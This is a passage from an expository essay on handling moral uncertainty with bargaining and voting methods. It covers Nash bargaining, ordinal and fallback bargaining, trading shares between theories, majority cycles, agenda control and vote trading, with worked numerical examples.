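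- **Random dictator:** a lottery picks one theory to decide, with chances equal to the credences.
- **An outside default:** the person does nothing, for example, or does whatever is best on non-moral grounds.

The choice of disagreement point has a large effect on the result. The lottery above, worth 0.8 to party 1 and 0.47 to party 2, was calculated with anti-utopia as the disagreement point. If a random dictator decides when there is no deal, party 1 can already expect 0.8, so it would gain nothing from that lottery. The solution moves to a 64% chance of A and a 36% chance of B, worth about 0.89 to party 1 and 0.25 to party 2. The weights now count twice, once as the odds of being dictator and again as exponents. B is chosen with certainty only when party 1's weight is between about 44% and 56%.

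Greaves and Cotton-Barratt illustrate a different weakness of anti-utopia with the example of Abdullah, who must choose among four grant applications. He is unsure whether all sentient creatures matter morally or only humans do.

| Application | Score if all sentient creatures matter | Score if only humans matter |
|---|---|---|
| Cash transfers to poor communities | 10 | 10 |
| Leaflets promoting veganism | 20 | 0 |
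| Eradicating a disease that mostly affects humans | 15 | 9 |
| Migraine research that injects rats with random chemicals | −50 | 0 |

If Abdullah gives each view equal credence and takes the worst scores in the whole table as the disagreement point, the rat experiments affect his choice even though they are not a serious contender. The cash transfers have gains of 60 and 10, with a product of 600, while eradicating the disease has gains of 65 and 9, with a product of 585, so he chooses the cash transfers. (With equal weights, leaving out the exponents doesn't change the order.) Without the rat experiments, the disagreement point would be 10 and 0. The cash transfers would then have a product of 0 × 10 = 0 and eradication 5 × 9 = 45, so he would switch to eradication.

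Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's remedy is to take the worst scores only from options on the Pareto frontier, where nobody can do better without someone else doing worse. They note that this remedy also works for weighted sums that first rescale the theories' scores to an equal spread.

### Budgets, coins and tiny credences

Multiplying gains tends to favour splitting a budget. James, another of Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's examples, is torn between giving to a poverty charity and an animal welfare charity. Suppose each theory values every pound spent on its own cause equally and places no value on money spent on the other. Maximising a weighted sum then puts the whole budget into one charity unless the two tie. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, the Nash product is largest when the poverty charity's share of the money equals James's credence in the theory that favours it.

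Many donors like this kind of split, but their reasons may differ from the formula's basis for favoring it. Giving the entire budget to the poverty charity with probability p, and to the animal charity otherwise, has the same expected utility for each theory as the split. The gamble and the split therefore have the same Nash product, so the method ranks them equally. It averages each theory's utility over the possible outcomes before multiplying the averages together, so it avoids leaving a theory with a low average but doesn't avoid gambles.

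Greaves and Cotton-Barratt doubt that people who want to split their donations would be just as happy to toss the coin. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, isn't sure he shares that intuition. Another defense of the coin is that if thousands of donors tossed it, their combined donations would be split almost the same way. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt reply that this solves a coordination problem among donors, and that we should first work out what one uncertain person ought to do.

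Bargaining does offer some protection against fanaticism, where a theory with a tiny credence determines the decision because the stakes are enormous if it is true. Heiyau is almost certain that insects aren't sentient, but about 10¹⁹ of them are alive at any time. Maximizing a weighted sum could therefore require her to devote nearly everything to reducing their suffering. Multiplying one theory's scores by a billion doesn't change the Nash solution. If Heiyau has only two options and anti-utopia is the disagreement point, a theory with 1% of her credence gets a 1% chance of determining which one she chooses.

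The protection can fail with other disagreement points. Suppose the common-sense theory, with 99% of the credence, scores its own option at 1 and the insect option at 0, while the insect theory has the reverse scores. Disagreement is worth 0 to the insect theory but −x to the common-sense theory. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's formula then picks the insect option for certain once x is above 99. The common-sense theory has so much to lose from disagreement that its 99% of the credence can't make up for it. (An agent that would lose heavily in a war would have the same weakness.)

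In their 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that bargaining is inferior to at least one version of the weighted sum, the one that first gives theories an equal spread of scores. Their two main complaints were that bargaining treats the coin and the split alike, and that its advice can change when a person considers several decisions together instead of one at a time. They thought the most plausible reason to resist their conclusion was fanaticism. But the equal-spread version also cancels out the effect of multiplying a theory's scores, so bargaining has a smaller advantage over it on fanaticism than over an ordinary weighted sum.

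The version published in 2024 is more favourable to bargaining. In a passage that Kaczmarek and colleagues quote, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt say that bargaining is not obviously superior to maximising expected choiceworthiness, but "neither is it clearly inferior".

### The scale that each party still needs

Bargaining removes the need to compare utilities between parties, but each party still needs a cardinal scale. If agents 1 and 2 both score B at 0.9, the Nash solution is B, but if both score it at 0.1, the solution is the 60–40 lottery. Their rankings are the same in both cases, so two ordinal agents couldn't tell which agreement the formula selects. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt concede this limit when they assume that every theory satisfies expected utility theory.

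Lloyd objects to the formula even for theories that have such a scale, because a scale inferred from lotteries also reflects attitudes to risk, and he sees no reason why a theory should get less money for being cautious. Suppose a donor has 60% credence in a theory that favours global health and 40% in one that favours future generations. If both theories are risk-neutral, the Nash solution can split the money 60–40. If the health theory is instead risk-averse, so that a share h of the budget is worth √h to it, health gets only about half the money with a random dictator as the disagreement point, and about 43% with anti-utopia.

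Some agents rank lotteries but violate the Independence axiom, for instance because they give extra weight to the worst possible outcome. In 1992, Ariel Rubinstein, Zvi Safra and William Thomson extended Nash's solution to such agents by restating it without utilities. Suppose two parties are considering an agreement y, and one demands x instead, with a chance p of getting x and otherwise no agreement. The demand is credible if that party prefers this gamble to y for certain. The other party can answer if it would rather insist on y, with the same chance p of success, than accept x. The agreement y is a solution if each party can answer every credible demand by the other.

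When both parties have ordinary utilities, this test picks out the agreement with the largest product. The parties don't have to assign numbers, but they must compare gambles with guaranteed outcomes. The test therefore can't be applied to an ordinal agent that ranks only guaranteed outcomes.

### Two parties with nothing but rankings

A bargaining solution for ordinal agents must meet a stricter condition than scale invariance. The agreement must stay the same when we replace a party's utilities with any others that rank the outcomes in the same order. Kıbrıs (2004), in *Nash Bargaining in Ordinal Environments*, calls this ordinal invariance and notes that no rule satisfies both it and Nash's other three conditions.

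According to Safra and Samet's *An Ordinal Solution to Bargaining Problems with Many Players*, a result that the game theorist L. S. Shapley proved in 1969 leaves only four ordinal solutions when two parties bargain. The parties can stay at the disagreement point, or either one can take all the gains. The fourth solution gives each party the most it could get if the other gained nothing, but they can't both get that much at once.

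Dividing a cake between two parties who care only about their own shares shows why. If each party's utility is its share, the possible agreements are the pairs of utilities that add up to 1, such as 0.5 and 0.5, and disagreement gives both 0. Suppose a rule chooses the even split.

We can now replace each utility u of party 1 with u², and each utility u of party 2 with 1 − (1 − u)², without changing how either party ranks the outcomes. If party 1 gets a share s of the cake, the new utilities are s² and 1 − s², which still add up to 1. The set of possible pairs is therefore the same as before, and so is the disagreement point. A rule that depends only on these numbers must choose 0.5 and 0.5 again. But party 1 now has a utility of 0.5 when its share is about 71%, so the rule divides the cake differently even though neither party's preferences have changed. The only divisions that avoid this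 give one party the whole cake, because 0 and 1 are the only numbers equal to their own squares.

The proof assumes that the rule depends only on utilities. A rule that can also depend on the physical outcomes can divide the cake in half without any information about utilities.

### A solution for three

Shapley later found an ordinal solution for three parties that is efficient and treats them alike. Safra and Samet describe how it works:

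1. Start with each party's utility at the disagreement point.
2. Find three new utility levels, one for each party, such that if any one party stays at its starting level while the other two move to their new levels, the result is exactly on the Pareto frontier. With three parties, there is only one such set of levels.
3. Treat the new levels as the starting point and repeat.

Suppose three parties are dividing a cake and start with nothing. The first round sets their levels at 1/2 each, because two parties can have half each if the third has none, although all three can't have half at once. In the next round, one party stays at 1/2 and the other two share the rest, which gives levels of 1/4. Further rounds give 3/8, 5/16 and so on, converging on 1/3. Each step depends only on which combinations are feasible, so relabelling the utilities doesn't change the division.

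With two parties, the same procedure alternates forever between the levels (0, 0) and (1, 1). If one party stays at 0, the other can have the whole cake, so both levels become 1. If one party then stays at 1, the other must have 0, so both levels return to 0.

Kıbrıs shows that the three-party rule is the only one that meets ordinal invariance, Pareto optimality, symmetry and a weak form of independence. The weak form guarantees that removing an unchosen agreement makes no difference only if the agreements used in the steps above remain available. The outcome can therefore depend on options that nobody chooses, as it does under the Borda rule. Many more rules become possible if we drop some of these conditions. In a companion paper, *Egalitarianism in ordinal bargaining*, Kıbrıs (2004) constructs infinitely many ordinal rules for three parties.

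Safra and Samet extended the solution to larger groups. With four or more parties there can be several sets of new levels, so they take each party's lowest level when the starting point is feasible and its highest when it isn't. *A non-cooperative approach to the ordinal Shapley-Shubik rule* (Vidal-Puga, 2015) describes a game in which three self-interested agents make offers to one another in pairs, without an arbitrator. The outcome approaches the three-party solution as the agents have more time to agree.

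None of this helps agents 1 and 2, or a person undecided between two ordinal theories. The rule also treats all parties alike, so it cannot account for unequal credences.

### Fallback bargaining

Shapley's impossibility proof for two parties relies on relabelling utilities so that every division of the cake takes the place of another. This cannot be done on a finite list, because a relabelling that keeps both the order and the set of numbers leaves every option where it was. More bargaining solutions are therefore possible for ordinal agents when they bargain over a finite list.

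*Fallback bargaining* (Brams and Kilgour, 2001) describes a procedure in which each party ranks the options and at first accepts only its favourite. If no option is acceptable to everyone, all the parties also accept their second choices, then their third, and so on until they all accept the same option.

| Round | Agent 1 accepts | Agent 2 accepts | Both accept |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | C | None |
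| 2 | A and B | C and B | **B** |

The procedure reaches the compromise between agents 1 and 2 in the second round, whereas majority voting, the Borda rule, the uncovered set, maximal lotteries and the plurality-weighted Borda rule all gave agent 1 its favourite. For Julia, the judge, the procedure also ends in the second round, when all three theories accept a retrial.

The procedure picks the option whose lowest place in any party's ranking is as high as possible. Some of the other names that de Clippel and Eliaz (2009) list for it reflect this priority for the worst-off party, such as the Rawlsian arbitration rule, after the philosopher John Rawls.

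But the procedure ignores weights. Agents 1 and 2 would also get B if their weights were 0.99 and 0.01, which is hard to defend when the weights are credences. Brams and Kilgour note that the outcome may change if the parties don't require unanimity, so one way to bring weights back is to require support from a set share of the total weight instead. If the threshold is 75%, agents 1 and 2 still choose B. If it is only 60%, agent 1 meets it alone and gets A in the first round.

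Cycles also remain a problem. In the hiring case, no applicant is in everyone's top two, so under unanimity all three tie in the third round. If an applicant needs only two thirds of the credence, A and C tie in the second round with 70% each.

The result also depends on which options are listed. Suppose agent 1 adds A′ and A″, two variants of A that are slightly worse for itself and slightly better for agent 2. Agent 1 now ranks A > A′ > A″ > B > C, and agent 2 ranks C > B > A″ > A′ > A. In the third round, agent 1 accepts all three versions of A, while agent 2 accepts C, B and A″. They settle on A″, so agent 1 gets almost everything it wanted. When there are only two agents and no option is better for both than another, their rankings are exact opposites, so fallback bargaining picks the middle of the list.

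A party might also refuse to accept anything worse than what it would get without a deal. According to the Russell Sage Foundation's *Steven J. Brams*, Brams planned to investigate whether an impasse makes agreement harder or helps the parties avoid unfair outcomes. To use an impasse as a limit, each party has to know where the impasse falls in its ranking. For agents 1 and 2, an impasse means war, which is a lottery over outcomes, so they can't place it if they rank only outcomes that involve no risk.

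### Giving each theory a share and letting them trade

Three related proposals deal with both the missing weights and the lottery. They give each theory control of a share of the person's money and time, proportional to the person's credence in that theory, and let the theories' representatives trade.

Plant (2022), in *Wheeling and dealing*, explains the idea by comparing it to everyday bargaining. If the representatives agree on the best use of the money, they all spend it on that. If their priorities are unrelated, each spends its own share. Someone with 60% credence in a theory that prioritizes reducing existential risk and 40% in one that prioritizes global poverty would therefore split their donations 60–40. If the representatives would undo each other's work, they look for a deal.

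This also limits how demanding a theory can be. Peter Singer argues that people in rich countries should give away much of what they have. A person with 10% credence in his view would donate about 10% of their resources, perhaps a little more, whereas a weighted sum could require them to give away nearly everything.

The important change for ordinal agents is in what happens if they reach no deal. In the moral parliament, the result was a lottery, and an ordinal delegate couldn't tell whether a compromise was better than that lottery. Here the result is a definite use of resources, so the delegate only has to rank one outcome against another. With Jane's savings, the representatives of total utilitarianism and anti-natalism can tell without cardinal utilities that they prefer malaria nets to two projects that undo each other.

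Numerical scores show how far the deal depends on each theory's share of the money. Kaczmarek and colleagues give total utilitarianism a score of 10 if all of Jane's money goes to fertility treatment, −10 if it all goes to contraception and 3 if it all goes to nets. Anti-natalism scores 10 for contraception, −10 for fertility treatment and 3 for nets. If the shares are equal and each theory funds its own project, both score 0, so both gain 3 by funding nets instead. If total utilitarianism had 80% of the money, it would score 6 when each funded its own project, so it would refuse to put everything into nets. With these scores, both theories gain from funding only nets when each has between 35% and 65% of the money. Outside that range, they can still agree to fund a mixture.

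Lloyd extends the market to time as well as money. Kathleen has to choose a career and decide where to donate. One of her theories holds that the world most needs her to do climate research, and the other that it most needs her donations to global health charities. The health representative can sell some of its working hours to the climate representative. Kathleen might then divide her career between climate research and a better-paid job in software, and give all her spare money to global health. If research jobs were only full-time, the climate representative might be unable to afford enough hours. Both representatives would then have her work in software, and each would donate its own share of the money.

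This kind of exchange only requires each side to rank bundles of hours and money. But both sides usually gain at many different prices, and choosing one is again a bargaining problem. Kaczmarek and colleagues use Nash's formula with equal exponents, because the credences have already determined the shares. They therefore consider only theories with a cardinal scale, a restriction they adopt for simplicity.

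Lloyd proposes a method, closely related to fallback bargaining, that also works for theories without such a scale. He first removes every outcome that some party likes less than having no deal, and every outcome that could be improved for one party without making another worse off. The parties then accept more and more of the remaining outcomes, each starting with its favourite and all moving at the same rate. Halfway through, for example, each accepts the half it likes best. They stop as soon as there is an outcome they all accept.

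Suppose the health representative would sell some of its hours for at least £10,000, and the climate representative would pay up to £40,000 for them. Lloyd's rule sets the price at the midpoint, £25,000. This doesn't contradict Shapley's result, because Lloyd's rule uses amounts of money as well as preferences. But the price depends on how money is measured. On a logarithmic scale, the midpoint is £20,000. Lloyd assumes that every resource has one correct measure, such as hours rather than the square or logarithm of hours. That is plausible for time and money, but less so for a list of policies or laws.

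Some decisions can't be divided. For these, Kaczmarek and colleagues suggest a lottery in which each theory's chance of winning equals the credence in it. In their example, a flood threatens 10 giraffes in one mineshaft and 20 canaries in another. A person can save all the animals in one shaft, or do nothing and save 6 giraffes and 12 canaries.

| Choice | Value if giraffes and canaries count equally | Value if a canary counts a quarter as much as a giraffe |
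|---|---|---|
| Save the giraffes | 10 | 10 |
| Save the canaries | 20 | 5 |
| Do nothing | 18 | 9 |
| Even lottery between the first two | 15 | 7.5 |

With equal credences, both representatives prefer doing nothing to the lottery, so they agree to do nothing. But they know they prefer it only because they can calculate the lottery's value. An ordinal representative, like a delegate in the moral parliament, could not do that calculation.

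When the representatives can't agree, the lottery may produce a result few people would accept. If someone has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing a man in front of a trolley to save two strangers, the lottery gives a 10% chance of pushing him. One of the paper's three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". They offer Bostrom's trick from the moral parliament as an alternative: the person does whatever the lottery would most probably have selected.

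Deals that cover several decisions can sometimes replace the lottery. Plant considers a diner with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong and 60% credence that it is permissible. Neither ordering some meat and some salad nor tossing a coin seems right. The representatives might instead agree that the diner will order the salad now and do more charity work later.

In Lloyd's example, a person has 100 units of money to spend now on D or E, and will have another 100 to spend later on E or F. The person gives two theories equal credence. Per unit spent, the first values D at 10, E at 2 and F at 1, and the second values D at 1, E at 2 and F at 10. If each theory's representative spends half of each sum, 50 units go to D, 100 to E and 50 to F, which both theories value at 750. If the representatives instead agree to spend the first 100 on D in return for spending the second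 100 on F, both theories value the result at 1,100. Representatives with only ordinal preferences could make the same trade as long as they could rank these two bundles.

But the theories have to know which choices are coming. If the person might never receive the second 100 units, a promise about how to spend them is a gamble. Lloyd has each theory judge such a promise as it would any other risky outcome, which an ordinal theory may be unable to do.

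## Cycles and inconsistent decisions over time

A deal to order the salad now and do more charity work later combines two decisions that the diner would otherwise make separately. Separate decisions are simpler, but a series of sensible votes can lead a person back to where they began, or to a result that every theory would have rejected at the start.

### What a cycle does to a decision-maker

In the hiring case, the majorities form a cycle. Suppose the manager has hired A on trial and can replace one applicant with another for £100. C beats A, so he pays to switch to C. B beats C, so he pays to switch again, and A beats B, so he pays a third time. He is back with A and has £300 less, which is worse according to all three of his moral views.

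He could avoid this by holding only two votes, the first between two applicants and the second between the winner and the third applicant. But the applicant who joins in the second vote always wins, so whoever sets the order decides who wins.

Delegates who look ahead can change the result, but it still depends on the agenda. Suppose the first vote is between B and C, and the winner faces A. In the second vote, A would beat B but lose to C. The first vote is therefore a choice between A and C, and C wins by 70 to 30. An agenda-setter who wants A and knows that the delegates look ahead can put A against C first and leave B until last.

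Newberry and Ord accept that their moral parliament can produce cycles when it compares options two at a time, and they call this a major theoretical defect. They also think that resisting fanaticism almost requires tolerating this defect, citing Nick Beckstead's 2013 result that every approach to uncertainty is problematically reckless (which here corresponds to fanaticism), problematically timid or intransitive.

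### One decision at a time, or all at once

The defect leads to a dilemma about how much to include in each motion. If the parliament makes narrow decisions one by one, a theory's delegates can't concede an issue they care little about in return for winning a later one they care about more. The resulting series of choices may then be worse, according to every theory, than another series the person could have chosen. Bundling decisions reduces the problem. A single decision about everything the person will ever do would remove it, but Newberry and Ord concede that this would offer "little or no practical guidance".

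Greaves and Cotton-Barratt use an example with two choices to show the drawback of narrow decisions. Jenny must either kill one person or let two die. She must also give $1 million either to reducing the risk of human extinction or to supporting homeless people. Half her credence is in total utilitarianism, which slightly favours killing the one and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. The other half is in common-sense morality, which slightly favours helping the homeless and strongly opposes the killing.

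| Package | Total utilitarianism | Common-sense morality |
|---|---|---|
| Kill one, reduce extinction risk | 10 | −10 |
| Let two die, reduce extinction risk | **9** | **9** |
| Kill one, support homeless people | −9 | −9 |
| Let two die, support homeless people | −10 | 10 |

If the theories bargain over each choice separately, neither has anything to offer the other. With anti-utopia as the disagreement point, Nash's solution is a fair coin toss for each choice. Each of the four possible combinations then has a 25% chance, and each theory's expected payoff is (10 + 9 − 9 − 10)/4 = 0. If they bargain over both choices at once, they agree to let two die and reduce extinction risk, which is worth 9 to each.

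Separate coin tosses also do badly when the credences are unequal. If Jenny's credence in total utilitarianism is p and she weights both coins to match, the tosses score 10 × (2p − 1) on average under total utilitarianism and the negative of that under common-sense morality. The compromise scores higher than the tosses under both theories whenever p is between 5% and 95%.

Greaves and Cotton-Barratt count this against bargaining. They want a method whose advice stays the same however a person divides up life's choices, because nobody can consider them all at once. They call this property small-world consistency. A weighted sum has it if the theories treat the issues as independent. If Jenny kills, common-sense morality loses 19 points and total utilitarianism gains only 1, so the weighted sum is higher if she lets the two die. It is also higher if she reduces extinction risk.

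But this works only if the units stay fixed. If Jenny rescales both theories for each choice so that they have equal spreads, the differences of 1 and 19 become the same size, and the options' totals tie in both choices.

Bundling choices can also help when theories provide only rankings. When Jenny considers the two choices separately, the theories rank the options in opposite orders, and the Borda rule produces a tie each time. When the theories rank the four packages instead, each package gets one point for every package ranked below it, so the compromise gets 4 points in total, two others get 3 each, and the last gets 2. The compromise wins because rankings of packages show which issue matters more to each theory, which rankings on the separate issues can't show.

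Separate votes can even produce a package that everyone ranks last. Suppose three theories have equal credence and a charity could start three projects. Each theory wants a different pair of projects, and all of them rank starting all three last because it would bankrupt the charity. If each theory votes for the two it wants, every project passes by two to one. In *Only a dictatorship is efficient*, Benoît and Kornhauser (2010) studied elections that fill the seats of an assembly one at a time and proved that such procedures are efficient only under extreme conditions.

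The number of packages grows quickly, however. Ten yes-or-no decisions produce 1,024 packages, and thirty produce more than a billion.

### Sequences that every theory counts as worse

Johan Gustafsson and Olle Torpman defended My Favourite Theory in 2014. In *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (2022), Gustafsson gives an argument against it that also applies to the Borda rule and variance voting.

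Suppose someone has 50% credence in each of two theories. They know that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of the theories, but they don't know which one. After reading it, they will have 60% credence in the theory it supports. They will then choose between a safe option and a one-sided option that is slightly better according to the newly favoured theory and much worse according to the other.

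| The paper supports | Option | Value under theory 1 | Value under theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | One-sided | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | One-sided | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

My Favourite Theory recommends the one-sided option whichever theory the paper supports. If theory 1 is true, there is a 60% chance that the paper supports it, so this plan has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 under theory 1, and the same under theory 2. Always choosing the safe option is worth 4 under both, so the recommended plan is worse whichever theory is true. The same happens for any shift in credence smaller than 25 percentage points.

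The Borda rule gives the same advice because, with only two options, it picks the one favoured by the theory with more credence. Variance voting does too, because equalising the spread of scores removes the difference between one theory's loss of three units and the other's gain of one. My Favourite Option and Lockhart's equal-range proposal fail in the same way.

The paper's conclusion also determines which choice the person faces, which may seem contrived. Gustafsson therefore gives a second case, in which an independent chance event determines which theory the one-sided option favours. That option is worth 7 under the favoured theory and 1 under the other, while the safe option is worth 6 under both. If the person always follows the theory in which they have 60% credence, the expected value is 5.3 under each theory, compared with 6 if they always choose the safe option.

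Gustafsson thinks any method without a common unit will have this trouble. Without one, a person facing either choice can say only that two theories disagree and one has slightly more credence, so it is hard to justify following the other.

A weighted sum with a fixed exchange rate avoids the problem, even if the rate is arbitrary. Suppose one unit of value under theory 2 counts as k units under theory 1. When the paper supports theory 1, the one-sided option has the higher sum only if 0.6 × 1 is more than 0.4 × 3k, so k must be below 1/2. When the paper supports theory 2, k must be above 2. No single exchange rate meets both conditions, so the one-sided option never has the higher sum in both cases.

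The argument doesn't depend on moral evidence. Suppose two equally powerful agents know that one of them, with even odds, will soon become slightly stronger. If the stronger one always gets its way in these choices, each agent expects 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 1 = 3, although each could have had 4.

### Planning ahead, binding oneself and bundling

Foresight alone doesn't solve Gustafsson's problem. The person can predict both choices correctly and still make them, because each follows from the method they use. Foresight can also fail when delegates vote on many issues in turn. *Strategic Sequential Voting in Multi-Issue* models perfectly rational voters who know one another's preferences and decide a series of yes-or-no issues. In some cases, nearly every other combination of decisions would be better for all the voters than the one they reach. Changing the order of the issues doesn't completely prevent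 this.

The person could instead choose a plan before reading the paper and stick to it, which philosophers call resolute choice. Each theory would prefer the one-sided option only when that option favors it, so neither would choose a plan that always takes it. Gustafsson objects that the person would have to ignore the new moral evidence, and that the moment of planning is no more important than later moments.

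These objections are weaker when the agents are rivals. Becoming stronger isn't evidence that an agent's values are correct, and the date when the agents sign a contract is a natural one to privilege. But whichever agent becomes stronger could gain by breaking the contract, so the plan needs a way to enforce it.

If the manager binds himself to earlier votes, their order also matters. If he first decides that A is better than B, and then that B is better than C, he must rank A above C to stay consistent, although 70% of his credence favours C. If he starts with B over C and C over A, he must rank B above A. According to *The Condorcet set*, this path-dependence arises whenever separate majority votes on connected questions produce inconsistent answers.

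Bundling gives a better result in Gustafsson's case if the person applies the Borda rule to complete plans. There are four plans, because the person can take either option after either piece of news. Always playing safe gets 4 points, and the other plans get 3, 3 and 2, the same scores as Jenny's packages. But a choice now depends on options that are no longer available. After reading that the paper supports theory 1, the person plays safe partly because of what they could have chosen if it had supported theory 2. Gustafsson finds this implausible.

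*Democracy beyond majoritarianism* describes a less demanding way to link decisions, called storable votes, which Alessandra Casella proposed in 2005. Voters receive additional votes for each decision and can save them for decisions they care about more. If each of Jenny's theories has two votes, total utilitarianism can cast both on the donation and common-sense morality can cast both on the killing. This produces the compromise without a contract or a ranking of the packages. However, knowing when to save votes requires some idea of which decisions are coming.

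### Why majorities wander when there are several issues

Many decisions are about amounts, such as how much to spend on each of several programmes. Majority rule usually works well when there is only one amount to set. Suppose each voter has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. The economist Duncan Black proved in 1948 that the median voter's ideal then beats every alternative in a majority vote.

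With two or more amounts, a stable result is rare. Miller (2014), in *The Spatial Model of Social Choice and Voting*, explains why by treating each policy as a point on a plane. Each voter has an ideal point and prefers whichever policy is closer to it. Charles Plott showed in 1967 that, with an odd number of voters who all have different ideal points, a point can remain unbeaten only if it is one voter's ideal and the other voters can be paired so that each pair's ideal points lie on opposite sides of it along a straight line. With three voters, all three ideal points must therefore lie on one line, and the slightest sideways move by one of them leaves no point unbeaten.

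An example with three parties shows what happens without this balance. Any two of them hold a majority of the seats. The parties are deciding how many millions to spend on each of two programmes. Party 1's ideal is (2, 2), party 2's is (8, 2) and party 3's is (2, 8).

| Proposal | Distance from party 1's ideal | Distance from party 2's ideal | Distance from party 3's ideal | Who votes for it over the previous one |
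|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) | 2.8 | 4.5 | 4.5 | Starting point |
| (4, 1) | 2.2 | 4.1 | 7.3 | Parties 1 and 2 |
| (0, 2) | 2.0 | 8.0 | 6.3 | Parties 1 and 3 |
| (8, 9) | 9.2 | 7.0 | 6.1 | Parties 2 and 3 |

Three majority votes move the parties from (4, 4) to (8, 9), which all of them like less than the point they started from.

McKelvey (1979), in *General Conditions for Global Intransitivities in Formal Voting Models*, proved that when there are several dimensions, a series of majority votes can generally lead from almost any point to almost any other. He had proved a version in 1976 for voters who prefer policies closer to their ideal, and the later theorem covers much more general preferences. Both theorems apply only when every point loses to some other point in a majority vote. An agenda-setter can control the result completely only if they also know every voter's preferences and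 the voters vote honestly at each step instead of looking ahead.

In practice, the setter's power has limits. Miller describes them using the yolk, the smallest circle that touches every median line (a line with no more than half of the ideal points on either side). A single vote can move the result away from the yolk's centre by at most twice the radius. The radius is about 1.8 in the example, so the limit is about 3.5 per vote. Feld, Grofman and Miller conclude in *Limits on Agenda Control* that an agenda-setter can move a result towards the centre much more easily than away from it.

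Miller's simulations suggest that the yolk is small when several hundred voters have widely scattered ideals. This is less reassuring for a moral parliament, because all of a theory's delegates have the same ideal. A hundred delegates from three theories form only three clusters, and clustering can make the yolk much larger. The uncovered set offers more protection, since it never includes a policy that is worse for everyone than some other policy, as (8, 9) is.

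If one party has more than half the seats, the instability disappears, because that party can dictate the result. With 51% of the seats, party 2 would get (8, 2) however strongly the others objected.

Requiring a larger majority also creates stability. Joseph Greenberg proved in 1979 that with m issues, there is always a policy that no alternative can defeat if a change needs more than m/(m + 1) of the votes. The threshold is two thirds for two issues and about 91% for ten. At the 91% threshold, a party with a tenth of the seats can block any change, which benefits whoever likes the existing policy.

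### Who benefits from committees and fixed agendas

Real legislatures seem much more stable than one would expect from McKelvey's theorem. In 1979 Kenneth Shepsle offered an explanation called structure-induced equilibrium, in which restrictions on what members can propose preserve a result that unrestricted majority voting would overturn. For example, a legislature might vote on one issue at a time and forbid proposals that change two at once.

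In the budget example, parties 1, 2 and 3 want to spend 2, 8 and 2 on the first programme and 2, 2 and 8 on the second, so the median is 2 for both. The stable result is (2, 2), which is what party 1 wants. Parties 2 and 3 would both prefer (5, 5), but they can't propose it because it changes both amounts.

The result also depends on how the parties define the issues. If they vote instead on total spending and on how much more the first programme gets than the second, the result is (5, 5), which is equally far from all three ideals. Their ideal totals are 4, 10 and 10, so the median is 10. Their ideal differences are 0, 6 and −6, so the median is 0. Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2019), in *Voting on multiple issues*, show that redefining the issues in this way can improve voters' welfare overall. Here party 1 loses and the other two gain.

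A committee can also create stability by controlling which proposals reach a vote. Suppose current policy is (4, 4) and party 2 controls a committee with the sole right to propose changes, which the others can only accept or reject. Party 2 can propose (4.8, 2), which is closer to its own ideal and very slightly closer to party 1's. Parties 1 and 2 pass it, and party 3's distance from its ideal rises from 4.5 to 6.6. The committee can block any change it dislikes by proposing nothing.

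Shepsle and Weingast, in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, argue that these two powers aren't enough to keep a committee in control. In the US Congress, other members can force a bill out of committee with a discharge petition, or amend what the committee proposes. If the parties in the example could amend the proposal to (3, 4), parties 1 and 3 would both vote for the change. Party 2 therefore keeps its advantage only while some further rule prevents the others from making amendments. But allowing amendments brings back the instability that the committee was supposed to prevent.

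A person who runs a moral parliament sets the agenda and defines the issues, so they could arrange the votes to reach the answer they already wanted, perhaps without noticing. Before voting, rival agents would have to negotiate how the agenda is set and how the issues are defined. In the example, party 1 would want separate votes on the two programmes, while party 2 would want the sole right to make proposals.

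## Vote trading between delegates

Delegates who don't control the agenda can still link issues by trading votes. A delegate trades its vote on an issue it considers minor for another delegate's vote on an issue it considers major. Legislators have long done this, and the practice is called logrolling. In *The Calculus of Consent* (1962), James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock put it at the centre of their defence of majority voting. Casella and Macé (2020), in *Does Vote Trading Improve Welfare?*, quote Tullock's prediction that once logrolling is normal, "the problem of the cyclical majority vanishes", but later work showed that trades and cycles usually occur together.

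### A trade that needs only rankings

Vote trading suits delegates with ordinal preferences because they only have to rank packages of outcomes, without saying how much more one issue matters than another. Suppose three parties each hold a third of the seats and vote on two measures, a and b.

| Party | First choice | Second | Third | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | a alone | Both | Neither | b alone |
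| Y | b alone | Both | Neither | a alone |
| Z | Neither | a alone | b alone | Both |

In separate votes, only X supports a and only Y supports b, so both measures fail by two to one. But X and Y would each rather pass both measures than neither. If X promises to vote for b and Y promises to vote for a, both measures pass.

X and Y could both tell that this was a good deal without using numerical utilities. Majority voting, unlike the moral parliament's lottery, makes the result without a deal certain, so they only have to compare two packages.

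Once they have agreed, each party does better by breaking its promise, whatever the other does. If Y keeps its promise, X can vote against b and get a alone, its favourite result. If Y breaks its promise, X gets neither measure by breaking its own, but gets b alone, its worst result, by keeping it. The same reasoning applies to Y. This is the same prisoner's dilemma that arose with the lottery, but now the parties can recognise it from their rankings alone.

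Z also gains if X reneges, because Z prefers a alone to both measures. Y can then withdraw its support for a, so that neither measure passes, as before the trade. Y and Z both prefer this to a alone. Majorities prefer both measures to neither, a alone to both, and neither to a alone.

The order of the votes matters too. If the parties vote on a first, Y has to deliver its vote before X does. A commenter in *Polymath-style attack on the Parliamentary Model for moral uncertainty* pointed out that delegates would then bargain over the order of the bills, and suggested voting on all the bills at once. That stops X from waiting to see what Y does, but X still gains by reneging. Casella and Macé describe experiments by Urs Fischbacher and Simeon Schudy in which people voted on issues one after another and could see how everyone had voted. Participants did some favours for each other, but approved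 earlier issues more often than later ones.

In some parliaments, delegates have nothing to trade. Agent 1 has 0.6 of the votes and wins every majority vote alone, so it doesn't need agent 2's votes. Delegates also have nothing to trade if the parliament makes only one decision. Another commenter in the thread proposed adding dummy bills that the delegates would believe were real, but admitted that this was "quite ugly".

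### Why such a trade implies a cycle

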